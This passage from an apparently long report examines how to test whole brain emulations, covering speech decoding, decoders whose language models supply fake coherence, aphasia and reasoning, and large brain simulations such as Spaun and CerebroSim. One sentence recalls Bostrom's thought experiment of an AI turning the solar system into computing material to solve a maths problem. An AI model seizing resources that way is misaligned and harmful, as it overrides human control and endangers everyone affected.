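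The readout can also detect verbal thought that nobody asked the model to express. Kunz and colleagues had one participant memorise three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then move a joystick in those directions. While the participant waited to move, all three directions could be decoded from one speech-related area. This did not happen with a single arrow, or with a drawn line that required the same sequence of movements. The participant was probably repeating the words for the arrows silently. The signal was stronger when the participant was told to memorise the arrows as words rather than as a picture. The effect was weaker in a second participant. If the original had shown this pattern before the scan, finding it in the emulation would suggest that the emulation was also using words to think.

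A poor readout proves much less. When Kunz and colleagues asked participants to think about things such as a favourite film quotation, the decoded sentences were mostly gibberish, but that doesn't show that the participants' thoughts were incoherent. Testers of an emulation could record every modelled neuron, not just those near an electrode, which would make their job easier in one respect. They could also train a decoder on the living person and apply it to the emulation unchanged. If it worked, the emulation would be using much the same neural code as the original, but a failure might be due to ordinary drift, since neurons' firing rates also change over time in living people.

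A generic emulation needs time to learn before any of this is useful. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, children begin to link words to meanings and communicate with them between six months and three years of age, and some brain areas respond selectively to language by age four. Four simulated years of ordinary care would therefore be a fair first deadline. A tester might double that, since a network with an adult's layout could learn more slowly than a child's. The emulation would need companions as well as recordings, and the companions would have to talk at the speed it runs.

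Even if the model learned to talk, the result would be ambiguous, as with any skill learned after the scan. One control would give the same upbringing to a second model with the same cells and learning rules but shuffled connections. If the second model learned to talk just as well, the scanned wiring would explain little of the first model's success. This control would be expensive, and it might mean deliberately raising a damaged mind.

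### When the decoder supplies the coherence

Reading words from a brain model creates a risk that a simulated mouth avoids. Neural signals are noisy, so most speech decoders rely partly on a language model, which estimates how likely a string of words is in ordinary use. In simplified form, the decoder chooses the word sequence *W* that maximises

*P*(*x* | *W*) × *P*(*W*)

where *x* is the neural recording. The first factor measures how well the recording fits the words, and the second is the language model's estimate.

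Suppose an emulation's motor cortex is producing word salad. The recording fits "green the seven" ten times better than it fits "pay the invoice", but the decoder's language model gives "pay the invoice" a probability a million times higher. Together, these favor "pay the invoice" by 100,000 to 1, so the tester reads a sensible instruction that the emulation never produced. If the recording is pure noise, it fits every sentence about equally badly, so the language model determines the whole sentence.

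Something close to this has happened in research on EEG, which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024) set out a check in which decoders are trained on either real recordings or random noise and then tested on either, giving four combinations. If a decoder does as well on noise as on real recordings, it is probably not using the recordings. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that some systems perform about equally well on both, and concludes that many of the decoded words reflect the language model rather than the brain.

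Part of the problem is a shortcut called teacher forcing, which gives the program the correct previous words before it guesses each new one. Someone who has read "the bank returned the unpaid" has a good chance of guessing "cheque" without any brain data, so the score mostly measures how predictable the text was. In real use nobody knows the correct words in advance, so the program builds on its own guesses and its errors accumulate.

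The outputs can look impressive even without this help. In *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (2026), a decoder called GLIM was given random noise instead of brain recordings and still wrote grammatical sentences, although some made no sense, such as one beginning "He was the wife of". The paper's proposed alternative stopped producing coherent text when given noise, as a decoder used to measure coherence should.

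Kunz and colleagues guarded against the same error in a counting task. Participants counted shapes of a certain colour on a screen, without being told to count in words. The decoder then used a language model that contained only numbers and ignored their order, so "three, four, five" was as probable as "five, three, four". The decoded numbers still tended to rise during the count, while the same analysis of ordinary imagined sentences found no such rise. Because the language model supplied only the vocabulary, the order must have come from the participants.

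In a fair test of an emulation, testers could fix the decoder in advance, run it on noise and on scrambled activity from the same model, and publish what it produced with as little help as possible from a language model. They should also have the answers transcribed by people who haven't seen the questions, because a listener who expects an answer about invoices is quite likely to hear one.

### Thinking without words

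The rule could also reject a model that thinks well. Fedorenko and colleagues argue that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for thought, largely because brain damage can remove one and leave the other. They describe people whose severe aphasia affects both vocabulary and grammar but who can still do mathematics, plan, find their way around, reason about causes and understand what someone else believes.

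The most detailed recent evidence comes from Kean and colleagues' study of two such people, S.A. and G.S. Both had extensive damage to the language areas. They scored at or near chance on tests of grammar and had marked trouble working out who did what to whom in sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin". Kean and colleagues gave them puzzles in which a hidden rule turned one list of numbers into another. In one puzzle, "5, 7" became "7, 5, 7". S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from people without aphasia. On 30 problems that involved completing patterns of shapes, S.A. solved 25 and G.S. solved 26, both well above the average for their age.

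Brain scans of healthy adults supported the same conclusion. The language areas' response to sentences was more than four times as large as their small response to working out the number rules. Harder logical deductions produced no more activity there than easier ones. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning*, a study that used magnetic pulses to inhibit small areas of healthy people's brains, gives more limited support. It found that inhibiting a part of Broca's area, which researchers associate with grammar, impaired reasoning about language but not logical deduction. Inhibiting an area associated with logic made deduction somewhat worse, but not significantly.

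Older evidence points the other way. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* found hardly any people with severe loss of comprehension who could still reason well. In one task, patients had to discover the rule for sorting a set of cards. About 70% managed at least two of the six categories, but nobody with severe language impairment did. In another task, patients arranged pictures in order. One of the four people with Wernicke's aphasia got 70% right, and the other three were among the ten worst performers. Many people with Broca's aphasia, who mainly have trouble producing grammatical speech, did well on both tasks.

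Kean and colleagues respond to such findings by arguing that language areas lie close to areas that support reasoning, so a stroke often damages both. A few people who keep one ability without the other are therefore more informative than many who lose both. This is a good argument that reasoning can survive without language, although two patients can't show how often it does. The studies also conflict less than they seem to, because the test results that Kean and colleagues emphasise concern grammar, and the older study also supports the view that grammar and reasoning are independent. It leaves more room for the idea that reasoning depends on knowing what words mean.

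Other critics think people use language to think as well as to communicate. In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull argues that language creates thoughts, primarily for communicating with oneself. If so, a model without language would lack those thoughts as well as the means to express them, and Bostrom's rule would be closer to a true requirement. But Watumull argues from aesthetics and linguistic theory, and a strong version of this view doesn't explain how the patients solve problems without grammar. More modestly, the philosopher Guy Dove told The New York Times (2024) that people don't need language to have thoughts but that it can enhance them. Someone thinking about democracy, for instance, might rehearse conversations about it. Kean and colleagues could accept much of this, since they allow that words help people learn ideas and keep track of intermediate results.

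Whether the rule works depends on whose brain the model copies. An accurate emulation of G.S. should solve nearly all the number puzzles but fail to explain any of them in words. It would meet Bostrom's threshold because it could do G.S.'s intellectual work, but it would fail his rule of thumb. The sensible fix is to limit the rule to people who could use language before the scan, or to compare the model's language with the original's.

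The learning clause would not always cover such a case. Some deaf children grow up for years with little or no language because nobody around them signs. Fedorenko and colleagues report that these children can still learn mathematics and gain sophisticated knowledge of the world, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. People who first encounter language as adults often never fully master its grammar. A faithful emulation of such an adult might have the same difficulty, even with patient teaching.

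The harder case is a model of a fluent speaker that comes out aphasic. If a few slices of tissue from the left hemisphere were damaged, the emulated bookkeeper might still check columns of figures but be unable to read a client's letter or advise the owner. Whether it met the intellectual-work threshold would depend on the weights. This kind of failure is probably less common than a general one, because a modelling error bad enough to abolish speech would usually damage reasoning too. A stroke destroys one region, but a wrong equation for a type of synapse affects every region that contains that type. When a model of a fluent speaker can't produce a sentence, its builders should first suspect a general fault, then test it with number puzzles before giving up on it.

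Testers should also check how the emulated person communicates and how fast the emulation runs. Millions of people sign or type instead of speaking, and a tester who accepted only speech would wrongly fail an accurate emulation of any of them. A listener could mistake a slow emulation for a silent one, since a milli-em (an emulation running at a thousandth of human speed) talking at a simulated 150 words a minute would produce one word every 400 seconds.

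### Speaking without a brain

Coherent speech is not enough to show that a whole brain emulation has succeeded, because language models can produce it too. They can hold long, sensible conversations after learning to predict text from enormous amounts of it, without copying the neurons and synapses of any brain.

In 2024 one could still say that language models had mastered language but not thought. The linguist Kyle Mahowald told The New York Times that fluent, grammatical text may or may not have coherent thought behind it, and he suspected that the models were starting to mimic the brain's language network but falling short on reasoning. His general point also holds for people, since Fedorenko and colleagues cite Williams syndrome and other conditions in which people have intellectual disabilities but close to typical language. But the claim that language models have mastered language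 and not thought is out of date for the best models.

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's language model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes the proof, which has 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof after running several independent checkers. Alpöge wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end. Bostrom had used the same problem in *Superintelligence*, in a thought experiment about an AI that turns the solar system into computing material to solve it.

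A language model can therefore meet the verbal part of Bostrom's rule and do intellectual work that mathematicians had failed to do for more than 150 years. But it isn't an emulation, and no improvement in its conversation or mathematics would make it one.

A personalised Turing test is also a poor remedy for the rule's weakness, at least when the questions stay within what the person once wrote. The language model in Wellyanto and colleagues' game passed for the author in some rounds by drawing on old messages, without any information about the author's synapses.

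A defender of the rule can reply that Bostrom wrote it for simulations of a human brain. The rule is for choosing among models already built by copying a brain, so a language model is not a candidate. This is the natural reading of the endnote, which is about what a brain simulation lacks until it can think.

The reply depends on what counts as a brain simulation, a term people use loosely. Max Schons told the Allen Institute that large language models are "in a sense" brain simulators because they reproduce some aspects of human behaviour, though he doesn't count them as emulations. If "simulator" is used this broadly, Bostrom's rule applies to language models, and they pass it. But the rule gives only a necessary condition, so a language model that passes has met one requirement and failed another. It would be a counterexample to the claim that coherent speech is sufficient, which Bostrom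 doesn't make.

The rule is harder to apply to mixed systems. Suppose a team builds a model from a real scan, finds that it babbles, and places a small language model between the simulated motor cortex and the simulated mouth to tidy up the output. The system contains a copy of a brain and speaks coherently, so it seems to satisfy the rule as its defenders read it, but all the coherence may come from the language model. Removing the language model would quickly show whether it does. If the team had instead trained the scanned synapses on text, as it might train a connectome to keep accounts, this test would be unavailable because there would be no separate program to remove.

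### How much a talking model proves

The value of coherent speech as evidence depends on how likely a bad copy would be to produce it. Bayes' theorem gives the relation. The odds that a model is a good copy after it talks sensibly are the odds beforehand, multiplied by

*P*(speech | good copy) / *P*(speech | bad copy)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the builders give their model a 1% chance of being a good copy before the test. A good copy would speak coherently half the time, and would otherwise fail because of a faulty body or similar problems. If the team set every synapse from the scan and from general laws of how synapses work, with no training on language, a bad copy might speak coherently one time in a thousand. Coherent speech is then 500 times as likely from a good copy as from a bad one, and hearing it raises the probability that the model is a good copy from 1% to about 83%.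 If the team also trained the model on a library of text, a bad copy might speak coherently 40% of the time. The ratio falls to 1.25, and the same conversation raises the probability only to about 1.2%.

Silence from an untrained model is weaker evidence of a bad copy than speech is of a good one. In the first example, a good copy stays silent half the time and a bad copy almost always does, so silence only halves the odds that the copy is good. Silence becomes more informative once the testers have ruled out a broken larynx, a failed decoder and a run too slow for anyone to notice speech.

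Coherent verbal thought is therefore not sufficient for emulation. It isn't strictly necessary, because an accurate emulation of someone with severe aphasia would lack it. If the person scanned could use language, it is close to necessary, provided that the model has a working means of expression and enough simulated time. It is also very good evidence of emulation, but only when the model's builders can show that its language came from the scan. They would need to publish how they set the synapses along with the transcript, since a fluent conversation looks the same whether or not the language came from the scan.

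## Large simulations that show brain-like activity

Researchers have built large simulations whose activity resembles a brain's in some respect, but no team has yet scanned a human brain, built a model from the scan and tried to talk to it. The six simulations below differ enormously in size and detail, and none takes its wiring from a connectome.

| Simulation | Size | Neuron model | Source of wiring |
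|---|---|---|---|
| IBM cat-scale cortex, 2009 | 1.6 billion neurons, 8.87 trillion synapses | Point neurons | Statistics from cat cortex |
| Spaun, 2012 | 2.5 million neurons | Point neurons | Calculated to perform functions the designers chose |
| Blue Brain rat microcircuit, 2015 | 31,000 neurons, 37 million synapses | Many compartments, with ion channels | Places where modelled branches touch, thinned to match measurements |
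| Fudan digital brain, 2023 | 86 billion neurons, 47.8 trillion synapses | Point neurons | Random, with probabilities from brain scans |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses | Hundreds of compartments | Atlas of connections between regions |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion neurons, 100 trillion synapses | Point neurons | Random, with probabilities from brain scans |

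Spaun is the only one of these simulations built to perform a range of mental tasks, and the two largest have about 34,000 times as many neurons as it does.

### IBM's cat-scale cortex

In November 2009, IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cerebral cortex. *The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) describes running it on 147,456 processors of Dawn, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The model covered the cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals to and from the cortex, and its synapses could strengthen and weaken with use. It ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than a living brain. Much of its wiring followed statistics from a detailed study of cat tissue, so the team knew roughly how many connections one layer of cortex should send to another, but not which neuron should connect to which.

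Dharmendra Modha, who co-wrote the paper, reported on his blog that a stimulus spread through the model in a pattern remarkably similar to those that experimenters find in real brains (Modha, 2009, *Archives for 2009*). The network also alternated between active and quiet periods, as brains often do during sleep or quiet waking. A demonstration film shows activity spreading across the layers after the team fed in the IBM logo, but Modha warned viewers that the network was not learning the logo.

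Modha also wrote that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat" and that there was not yet a recipe from neuroscience for wiring up a cognitive system. He presented the model as a scientific instrument. Two years earlier, when his team had simulated 8 million neurons with synthetic wiring, Modha (2007) had compared such simulators to the linear accelerators used in physics.

Much of this caution did not reach the public. The headline of Discover's *IBM's Billion-Neuron Simulation Can Match a Cat's Brainpower* based a claim about ability on the number of simulated neurons. The article also credited the simulation to BlueMatter, a separate IBM program that maps the long fibres of the human brain.

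The angriest response came from Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne. He had started the Blue Brain Project with IBM in 2005, and Modha's group at another IBM laboratory had since become a competitor. Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and sent copies to reporters. In the abridged letter printed in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, he calls the announcement a scam and the model "nowhere near a cat-scale brain simulation". He objected on scientific grounds that Modha's model neurons were too simple. Blue Brain's had many compartments and simulated electrical and chemical signals in much more detail.

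Markram was right that the term "cat-scale" misled people. But more detailed neurons would not have made the model behave like a cat, because nobody knew how to connect them. His own model had the same problem. The dispute hardly matters under the intellectual-work threshold, since neither model could do any of the work of the animal it was based on.

IBM's team did succeed by the standard of high-performance computing, where a run succeeds if it is large and fast and uses the hardware well. A team can meet this standard without comparing its model with an animal. The paper won the Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards achievements in that field, and Berkeley Lab reported that the runs had also helped Dawn's operators test the machine by using all of its processors and memory. Fudan University's team later wrote up its human-scale model as an entry for the same prize, and the Fugaku team presented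 its mouse cortex at the annual conference where the prize is awarded.

### Blue Brain and its missing criterion

*Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram and colleagues, 2015) describes the Blue Brain project's detailed simulation of a small piece of rat cortex. The model represents about a third of a cubic millimetre of the area that handles touch in a young rat, with 55 types of neuron distinguished by shape and 207 distinguished by shape and electrical behaviour. Nolte and colleagues later showed that adding one spike to this circuit changes all the activity that follows.

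The modellers had no connectome for this tissue. They placed digital copies of real neurons in the volume, found where their branches touched, and removed contacts until the numbers matched laboratory counts. They reported that the circuit then reproduced a range of experiments without further tuning. When they changed the modelled calcium concentration, the circuit switched between synchronised bursts and irregular firing. It was a fragment of tissue with no body, so it could not produce any of a rat's behaviour.

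The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung had already called the lack of a well-defined criterion for success a potentially fatal flaw of Blue Brain, in a book excerpted in Scientific American. Anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain, he argued, so Markram's attack on Modha cast doubt on Markram's work too. Seung thought that a personalised Turing test could eventually settle whether a simulation had succeeded. But such a test is useful only when the simulation is already close to the real thing, and until then researchers need another way to measure progress.

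Seung also objected to Blue Brain's wiring, which relied on Peters' Rule, the assumption that neurons connect at random wherever their branches meet. Experimenters had already found violations of the rule, and he expected many more. He concluded that a realistic simulation needs both a connectome and a good model of each type of neuron. Blue Brain had put its effort into neuron types and lacked a connectome, while the roundworm's modellers had a connectome but lacked good models of its neurons.

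The modellers say they have a different aim, to combine scattered data in one place and use the result to test hypotheses. A later rat model from the same line of research has 4.2 million detailed neurons and 13.2 billion synapses. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* presents it as a tool that complements laboratory work. One version included rules from electron microscopy about which parts of other cells each type of inhibitory neuron targets, so the modellers no longer relied only on chance contacts between cells.

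This is a fair answer for a research tool, which can succeed without being an emulation if it predicts something that experimenters then find in tissue. The answer fits less well with what Markram had told the public. In a 2009 lecture he promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years, which led people to expect more than a database of rat tissue.

The later model also has stronger evidence behind it than a realistic rhythm, because it reproduced several complex experiments with a single set of parameters, including millisecond-precise responses to stimuli. Each additional experiment rules out some of the parameter settings that would have fit the earlier ones. But in its assessment of the companion paper, *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, eLife warned that a model this large depends on many assumptions whose effects could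 compound and be hard to separate. Two wrong assumptions would go unnoticed if their effects cancelled in every experiment the team tried.

Blue Brain ended in December 2024, and the non-profit Open Brain Institute took over its models and software. According to an essay published with the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, the project produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals were harder to reach than expected.

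### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

The mouse model of 2025 combines some of IBM's scale with some of Blue Brain's detail. The Allen Institute supplied the biological data, and Japanese researchers helped run the model on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The institute's press article, *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, describes a cortex with 86 interconnected regions, and a film with the article shows it at rest. One second of activity took no more than 32 seconds to compute. Anton Arkhipov, one of the modellers, told GeekWire (2025) that even much smaller simulations with this much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

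Arkhipov explained that each neuron is a tree of hundreds of compartments, but the branches are modelled simply. The *Publication* page for Neulite, the software that ran the model, identifies the cells as "perisomatic", which means that the ion channels that shape a spike sit around the cell body and the branches only conduct signals passively. According to the Allen Institute's *Computational Modeling*, modellers fit such cells to the firing patterns of individual real neurons. A good fit shows that the model cell fires correctly when current enters its body, but it doesn't test how the cell responds to thousands of inputs spread over its branches.

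The wiring data came largely from an atlas of connections between regions. The model has about 2,900 synapses per neuron, fewer than half of the 6,300 in IBM's 2007 mouse-scale simulation.

The press article calls the model a "virtual copy of a whole mouse cortex" that could let researchers watch Alzheimer's disease or a seizure spread through the network. Arkhipov was more careful, telling GeekWire that a model can run on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or inaccurate. The model has no plasticity or neuromodulators, represents sensory input only crudely, and covers 10 million of the mouse's 70 million neurons. The team has shown that a computer can simulate a network of this size and detail. It is still unknown whether a network with more accurate wiring would behave like a mouse's cortex. Running a maze would also require the rest of the mouse's brain.

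### Two simulations on the human scale

In 2009 Modha predicted that a human-scale simulation at close to real speed might become possible in 2019. Fudan University in Shanghai published a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain in 2023. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds on 14,012 graphics processors when the neurons fired an average of seven times a second.

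The model's wiring starts from a type of magnetic resonance scan that tracks water moving along nerve fibres. The scan divides the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, and the model places an average of 834,000 neurons in each cube of cortex. The team used the scan to estimate how likely neurons in one cube are to connect to neurons in another, then set the individual connections at random. Lu and colleagues emphasise that this gives the model a personalised structure. It does have a particular person's large fibre bundles, but a person's memories depend largely on individual connections and their strengths, which the scan is far too coarse to resolve.

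They then tried to connect the model to a mental task. A volunteer looked at 18 pleasant scenes and rated each from 0 to 10 during a functional MRI scan, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The team adjusted the model until its simulated blood-oxygen signal tracked the volunteer's, and drove three pairs of the model's brain regions with currents fitted to the same scans. Across the cortex, the correlation between the simulated and real signals averaged 0.75. They also trained a statistical formula to predict the ratings from the volunteer's brain activity, then applied it to the model's activity. The predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.655 with the real ones.

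Lu and colleagues contrast this with earlier simulations of billions of neurons, which they say had no brain functions. But their model received activity derived from a brain that had already seen and judged the pictures, rather than seeing or judging them itself, and a separate formula turned the result into a rating. The fitting could also have introduced information about the ratings. The team dropped the first two pictures because the fit was poor. The sample was also small, and with 16 pictures a correlation of 0.655 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.24 to 0.87. A stronger test would fit the model to one set of pictures and predict the ratings of another.

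In September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues reported in *CerebroSim* a simulation with the same number of neurons and about twice as many synapses. It used 11.2 million processor cores of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Brain scans again set the probabilities of connection between small blocks of tissue. Within each block, the neurons follow a standard circuit pattern, and the synapses have random strengths and delays. Feng and colleagues kept the strengths fixed because they thought the biological evidence was too weak to set the parameters of plasticity across a whole brain.

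One of their memory-saving methods shows how little information such wiring contains. Instead of storing synapses, their software can regenerate a neuron's targets, delays and strengths whenever it fires, using a seed, a number that always produces the same apparently random sequence. In a test on 0.78% of the brain's regions, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8% of the original amount. The method works because the synapses follow a few statistical rules. No such rules could regenerate the synapses of a person who had worked as a bookkeeper for twenty years.

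Feng and colleagues simulated a normal brain and an epileptic one at rest. As evidence, they show the spikes of 5,638 neurons from the touch area of the cortex, or about one neuron in 15 million. The normal network fires steadily, while excitatory neurons in the epileptic one fire in irregular clusters. The team describes these patterns as consistent with healthy and disturbed cortex, and concludes that human-scale models are now practical for studying brain disorders and testing treatments. The simulation shows that the computing is practical, but a plot of resting activity can't show whether the model responds to treatment as patients do, which a doctor would need to know before trusting its predictions.

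### Why random wiring can look realistic

A network wired largely at random can behave like a brain mainly because the usual measurements are averages over very many neurons, and these averages depend little on which neurons are connected to which.

The average firing rate is the easiest to match. Suppose a neuron receives input from 1,000 others, each of which fires seven times a second at random moments. In any 20 milliseconds it receives about 140 spikes, give or take 12. If the modeller replaces all 1,000 sources with different neurons that fire at the same rate, the neuron still receives about 140 spikes, so it keeps firing at about the same rate despite the completely different wiring.

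If a simulation's average firing rate is wrong, the modeller can correct it by strengthening or weakening one kind of synapse everywhere. Lu and colleagues did this in a test of computing speed. They built one network with wiring based on brain scans and another, which they called an artificial brain, in which each cube of tissue connected only to two neighbours. No real brain is wired like the second network. They adjusted the excitatory synapses until the neurons in both networks fired 7.6 times a second on average, so a researcher could not have told the networks apart by that rate alone.

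A brain rhythm requires neurons to increase and decrease their firing together. Lu and colleagues label average rates of 7, 15 and 30 spikes a second with the names of brain rhythms (alpha, beta and gamma), but neurons that each fire seven times a second at unrelated moments produce nearly constant total activity, so an electrode would detect no wave.

Random networks can do this too, through a simple loop. Excitatory neurons fire and, after a short delay *d*, set off inhibitory neurons. The inhibition silences the excitatory neurons and then fades. Once it has fallen far enough, the excitatory neurons fire again and the cycle repeats. If the inhibition starts at strength *g*, fades exponentially with time constant *τ*, and releases the excitatory neurons when it falls to *θ*, one cycle takes

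*T* = *d* + *τ* ln(*g*/*θ*)

Very different settings give the same cycle:

| Network | Delay *d* | Fading time *τ* | Starting inhibition *g*/*θ* | Cycle *T* | Rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 ms | 10 ms | 7.4 | 25 ms | 40 per second |
| B | 5 ms | 20 ms | 2.7 | 25 ms | 40 per second |
| C | 11 ms | 20 ms | 2.0 | 25 ms | 40 per second |

An electrode would record the same 40-per-second rhythm from all three. Each row also describes a vast number of different networks, because *g* is a total over many synapses. A hundred inhibitory synapses of strength 1 give the same total as fifty of strength 2, or as a hundred unequal synapses that average 1, whether the differences come from learning or from a random number generator. The formula is a simplification, since real rhythms also depend on how synchronised the neurons are, but more elaborate models of this loop don't depend on the individual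 synapses either, for much the same reason.

Imaging loses even more detail. Lu and colleagues' functional MRI data give one value for each cube of tissue every 0.8 seconds. At seven spikes a second each, the 834,000 model neurons in an average cube of cortex fire about 4.7 million times in that period. Many different arrangements of those spikes would give the same value. In a picture task, activity in many regions also rises and falls as each picture appears, so some of the correlation between a model and a brain could come from this shared timing.

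A match between simulated and recorded brain activity is even weaker evidence if the model was fitted to produce it. When a modeller adjusts the synapses until a rhythm appears, the rhythm mainly shows that the model is flexible enough to produce it. A rhythm predicted from measurements of single cells is stronger evidence, because the prediction could have failed.

Agreement of this kind rules out some bad models, such as networks that fall silent or fire all at once. IBM's result is somewhat stronger evidence than a matching rhythm, because the route a stimulus takes depends on which layers connect to which. But the modellers had copied the statistics of those connections from cat tissue. The match suggests that the statistics were about right, but it provides almost no evidence about individual synapses, where a cat would store what it had learned.

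### Spaun, a small model that performs tasks

Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo took almost the opposite approach. Their model Spaun, described in 2012 in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*, has fewer neurons than the cortex of a mouse. It has one eye, which receives 28-by-28-pixel images, and a simulated arm that writes its answers.

Spaun performs eight tasks. It can recognise handwritten digits, copy their style, remember a list, count, answer questions about the items in a list and learn by trial and error which of three choices gives the most reward. It can also work out simple patterns, such as completing 5, 55 with 555 after seeing 1, 11, 111 and then 4, 44, 444. The designers do not alter the model between tasks, because a symbol in the image indicates which one to do. Some of its mistakes resemble those people make, as it also remembers the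 beginning and end of a list better than the middle.

These abilities come from its design. Eliasmith's team decided what each group of neurons should represent and calculate, then used a mathematical method to find connection strengths that would make spiking neurons do this. The groups correspond to brain areas such as the visual cortex and the basal ganglia (which help select actions), and they pass signals along routes known from anatomy. But the individual connections come from the team's theory of how a brain could do these tasks, not from any particular person's brain, so Spaun cannot contain a person's memories.

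On the 2008 roadmap's scale of detail, Spaun's neurons belong at level 4, but its organisation is closer to level 1, because the designers had to work out the information processing themselves. Spaun's success is therefore better evidence for a theory of cognition than for the idea that copying a brain's parts will reproduce its abilities.

Spaun also falls far short of doing a substantial share of a person's intellectual work. It might read the figures on an invoice one digit at a time, but it couldn't learn to keep accounts, because its abilities are fixed apart from the three-choice game. It answers questions about lists by writing digits and has no language in which to express a thought. Unlike the human-scale runs, though, it shows that spiking neurons can carry out recognisable reasoning, from image to written answer, if their connections are right for the task. CerebroSim, which has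 34,000 times as many neurons but connections drawn at random, has no comparable result.

### The same simulations under four standards

Zanichelli and colleagues on the State of Brain Emulation team scored twelve landmark simulations on ten biological dimensions and found that they modelled connectivity well but had little validation from behaviour. The full report scores each attempt from 0 to 3 on each dimension. No attempt scores highly on everything, and some dimensions are missing from every attempt.

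A model can score well for connectivity without copying a brain's wiring. On the report's scale of brain representations, complex statistical rules based on systematic biological studies rank just one step below an accurate connectome. The difference may hardly matter for a study of cortical rhythms, but it is crucial for an emulation, because a statistical rule describes what brains of a species have in common and leaves out what an individual brain has learned. The scores for behaviour are weak partly because a block of cortex with no eyes or muscles has no behaviour to compare with an animal's, and the models that do act in simulated bodies are mostly of worms, flies and fish.

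The comparison also helps explain why size has been a poor guide to success. The two human-scale runs have enough neurons for a minimal brain emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to better models is now a lack of experimental data. With a larger computer, Feng's team could add compartments to its neurons, but it would still not know which neurons to connect.

The table below compares the six simulations with the structural standard (minimal brain emulation), level 3 of the 2008 scale (a whole brain with a substantial range of basic activity), the intellectual-work threshold and the verbal-thought rule. The 2008 scale does not cover models of part of a brain, and the verbal-thought rule applies only to models of human brains.

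| Simulation | Minimal brain emulation | Level 3 | Intellectual-work threshold | Verbal-thought rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM cat-scale cortex | No: statistical wiring, part of the brain | Outside the scale, despite sleep-like activity | No: performs no task | Does not apply |
| Spaun | No: designed wiring, far too few neurons | No: a selection of functions, not a whole brain | No: eight tasks, and no original to compare | No: writes digits but has no language |
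| Blue Brain rat microcircuit | No: inferred wiring, a fragment of cortex | Outside the scale, despite realistic firing | No: performs no task | Does not apply |
| Fudan digital brain | No: enough neurons, but random wiring | Not shown: matches average rates and fitted scans | No: a separate formula produced the ratings | No |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | No: regional wiring data, cortex only | Outside the scale, despite resting activity | No: performs no task | Does not apply |
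| CerebroSim | No: enough neurons, but random wiring | Not shown: resting activity from one small area | No: performs no task | No |

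## Testing a model against the brain it copies

None of those six simulations took its wiring from a connectome, but researchers have used connectomes to model the nervous systems of the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. These animals can't explain their behaviour, but researchers can compare the model's activity with recordings, disturb model and animal in the same way, watch what the model does in a simulated body, and test whether it learns what the animal learns. Zanichelli and colleagues count the lack of standard criteria among the field's main challenges, and they want evaluations to cover behaviour and responses to disturbance as well as activity.

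### Predicting recorded activity

In the simplest test, researchers fit the model to part of a recording of an animal's neural activity and compare the model's predictions with the rest. A common score is the correlation *r* between predicted and recorded activity, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 when the two are unrelated.

The raw score makes models look worse than they are, because neurons don't respond in exactly the same way twice. If a mouse watches a film several times, a model that knows only the film can predict only the part of the response that repeats. Let *ρ* be the correlation between one neuron's responses to two showings. Against the average of *n* showings, even a perfect model of the film's effect can expect a score of only

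*c* = √(*nρ* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

The corrected score is *r*/*c*. For a neuron with *ρ* = 0.25, the ceiling for a single showing is 0.5, so a model with a raw score of 0.40 has a corrected score of 0.80. If the experimenters average ten showings, the ceiling rises to 0.88 and the same model's raw score rises to about 0.70. The corrected score is still 0.80, as it should be, because the model hasn't changed.

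The correction treats all variation between showings of the film as noise. Some of it is, but some may arise because the mouse was running, frightened, or remembering an earlier showing. A model could miss all of these effects and still have a corrected score of 1. This matters a great deal for an emulation because much of what a brain does, such as mental arithmetic, depends on its own state and not on what is in front of it.

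In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang, Fahey and colleagues trained an artificial neural network on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching videos. With a little extra data, the network could predict the activity of neurons in a new mouse. It also predicted responses to kinds of image that were missing from its training, such as fields of moving dots, which is a much harder test than predicting responses to familiar kinds. But the network's internal units don't correspond to the mouse's neurons, and its connections don't come from a connectome, so a researcher can't silence a particular cell in it and see how the others respond. It is an excellent simulation of how one part of the brain responds to images, but it doesn't simulate how the brain produces behavior.

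For fish, the main benchmark is ZAPBench, which Lueckmann and colleagues published in 2025. It uses a recording of more than 70,000 neurons in the brain of one larval zebrafish. A model receives a stretch of activity and forecasts roughly the next 30 seconds. Some of the best early entries predicted the brightness of each point in the brain without dividing the recording into neurons. Because these models didn't represent neurons or the connections between them, they could not have been emulations, however well they scored.

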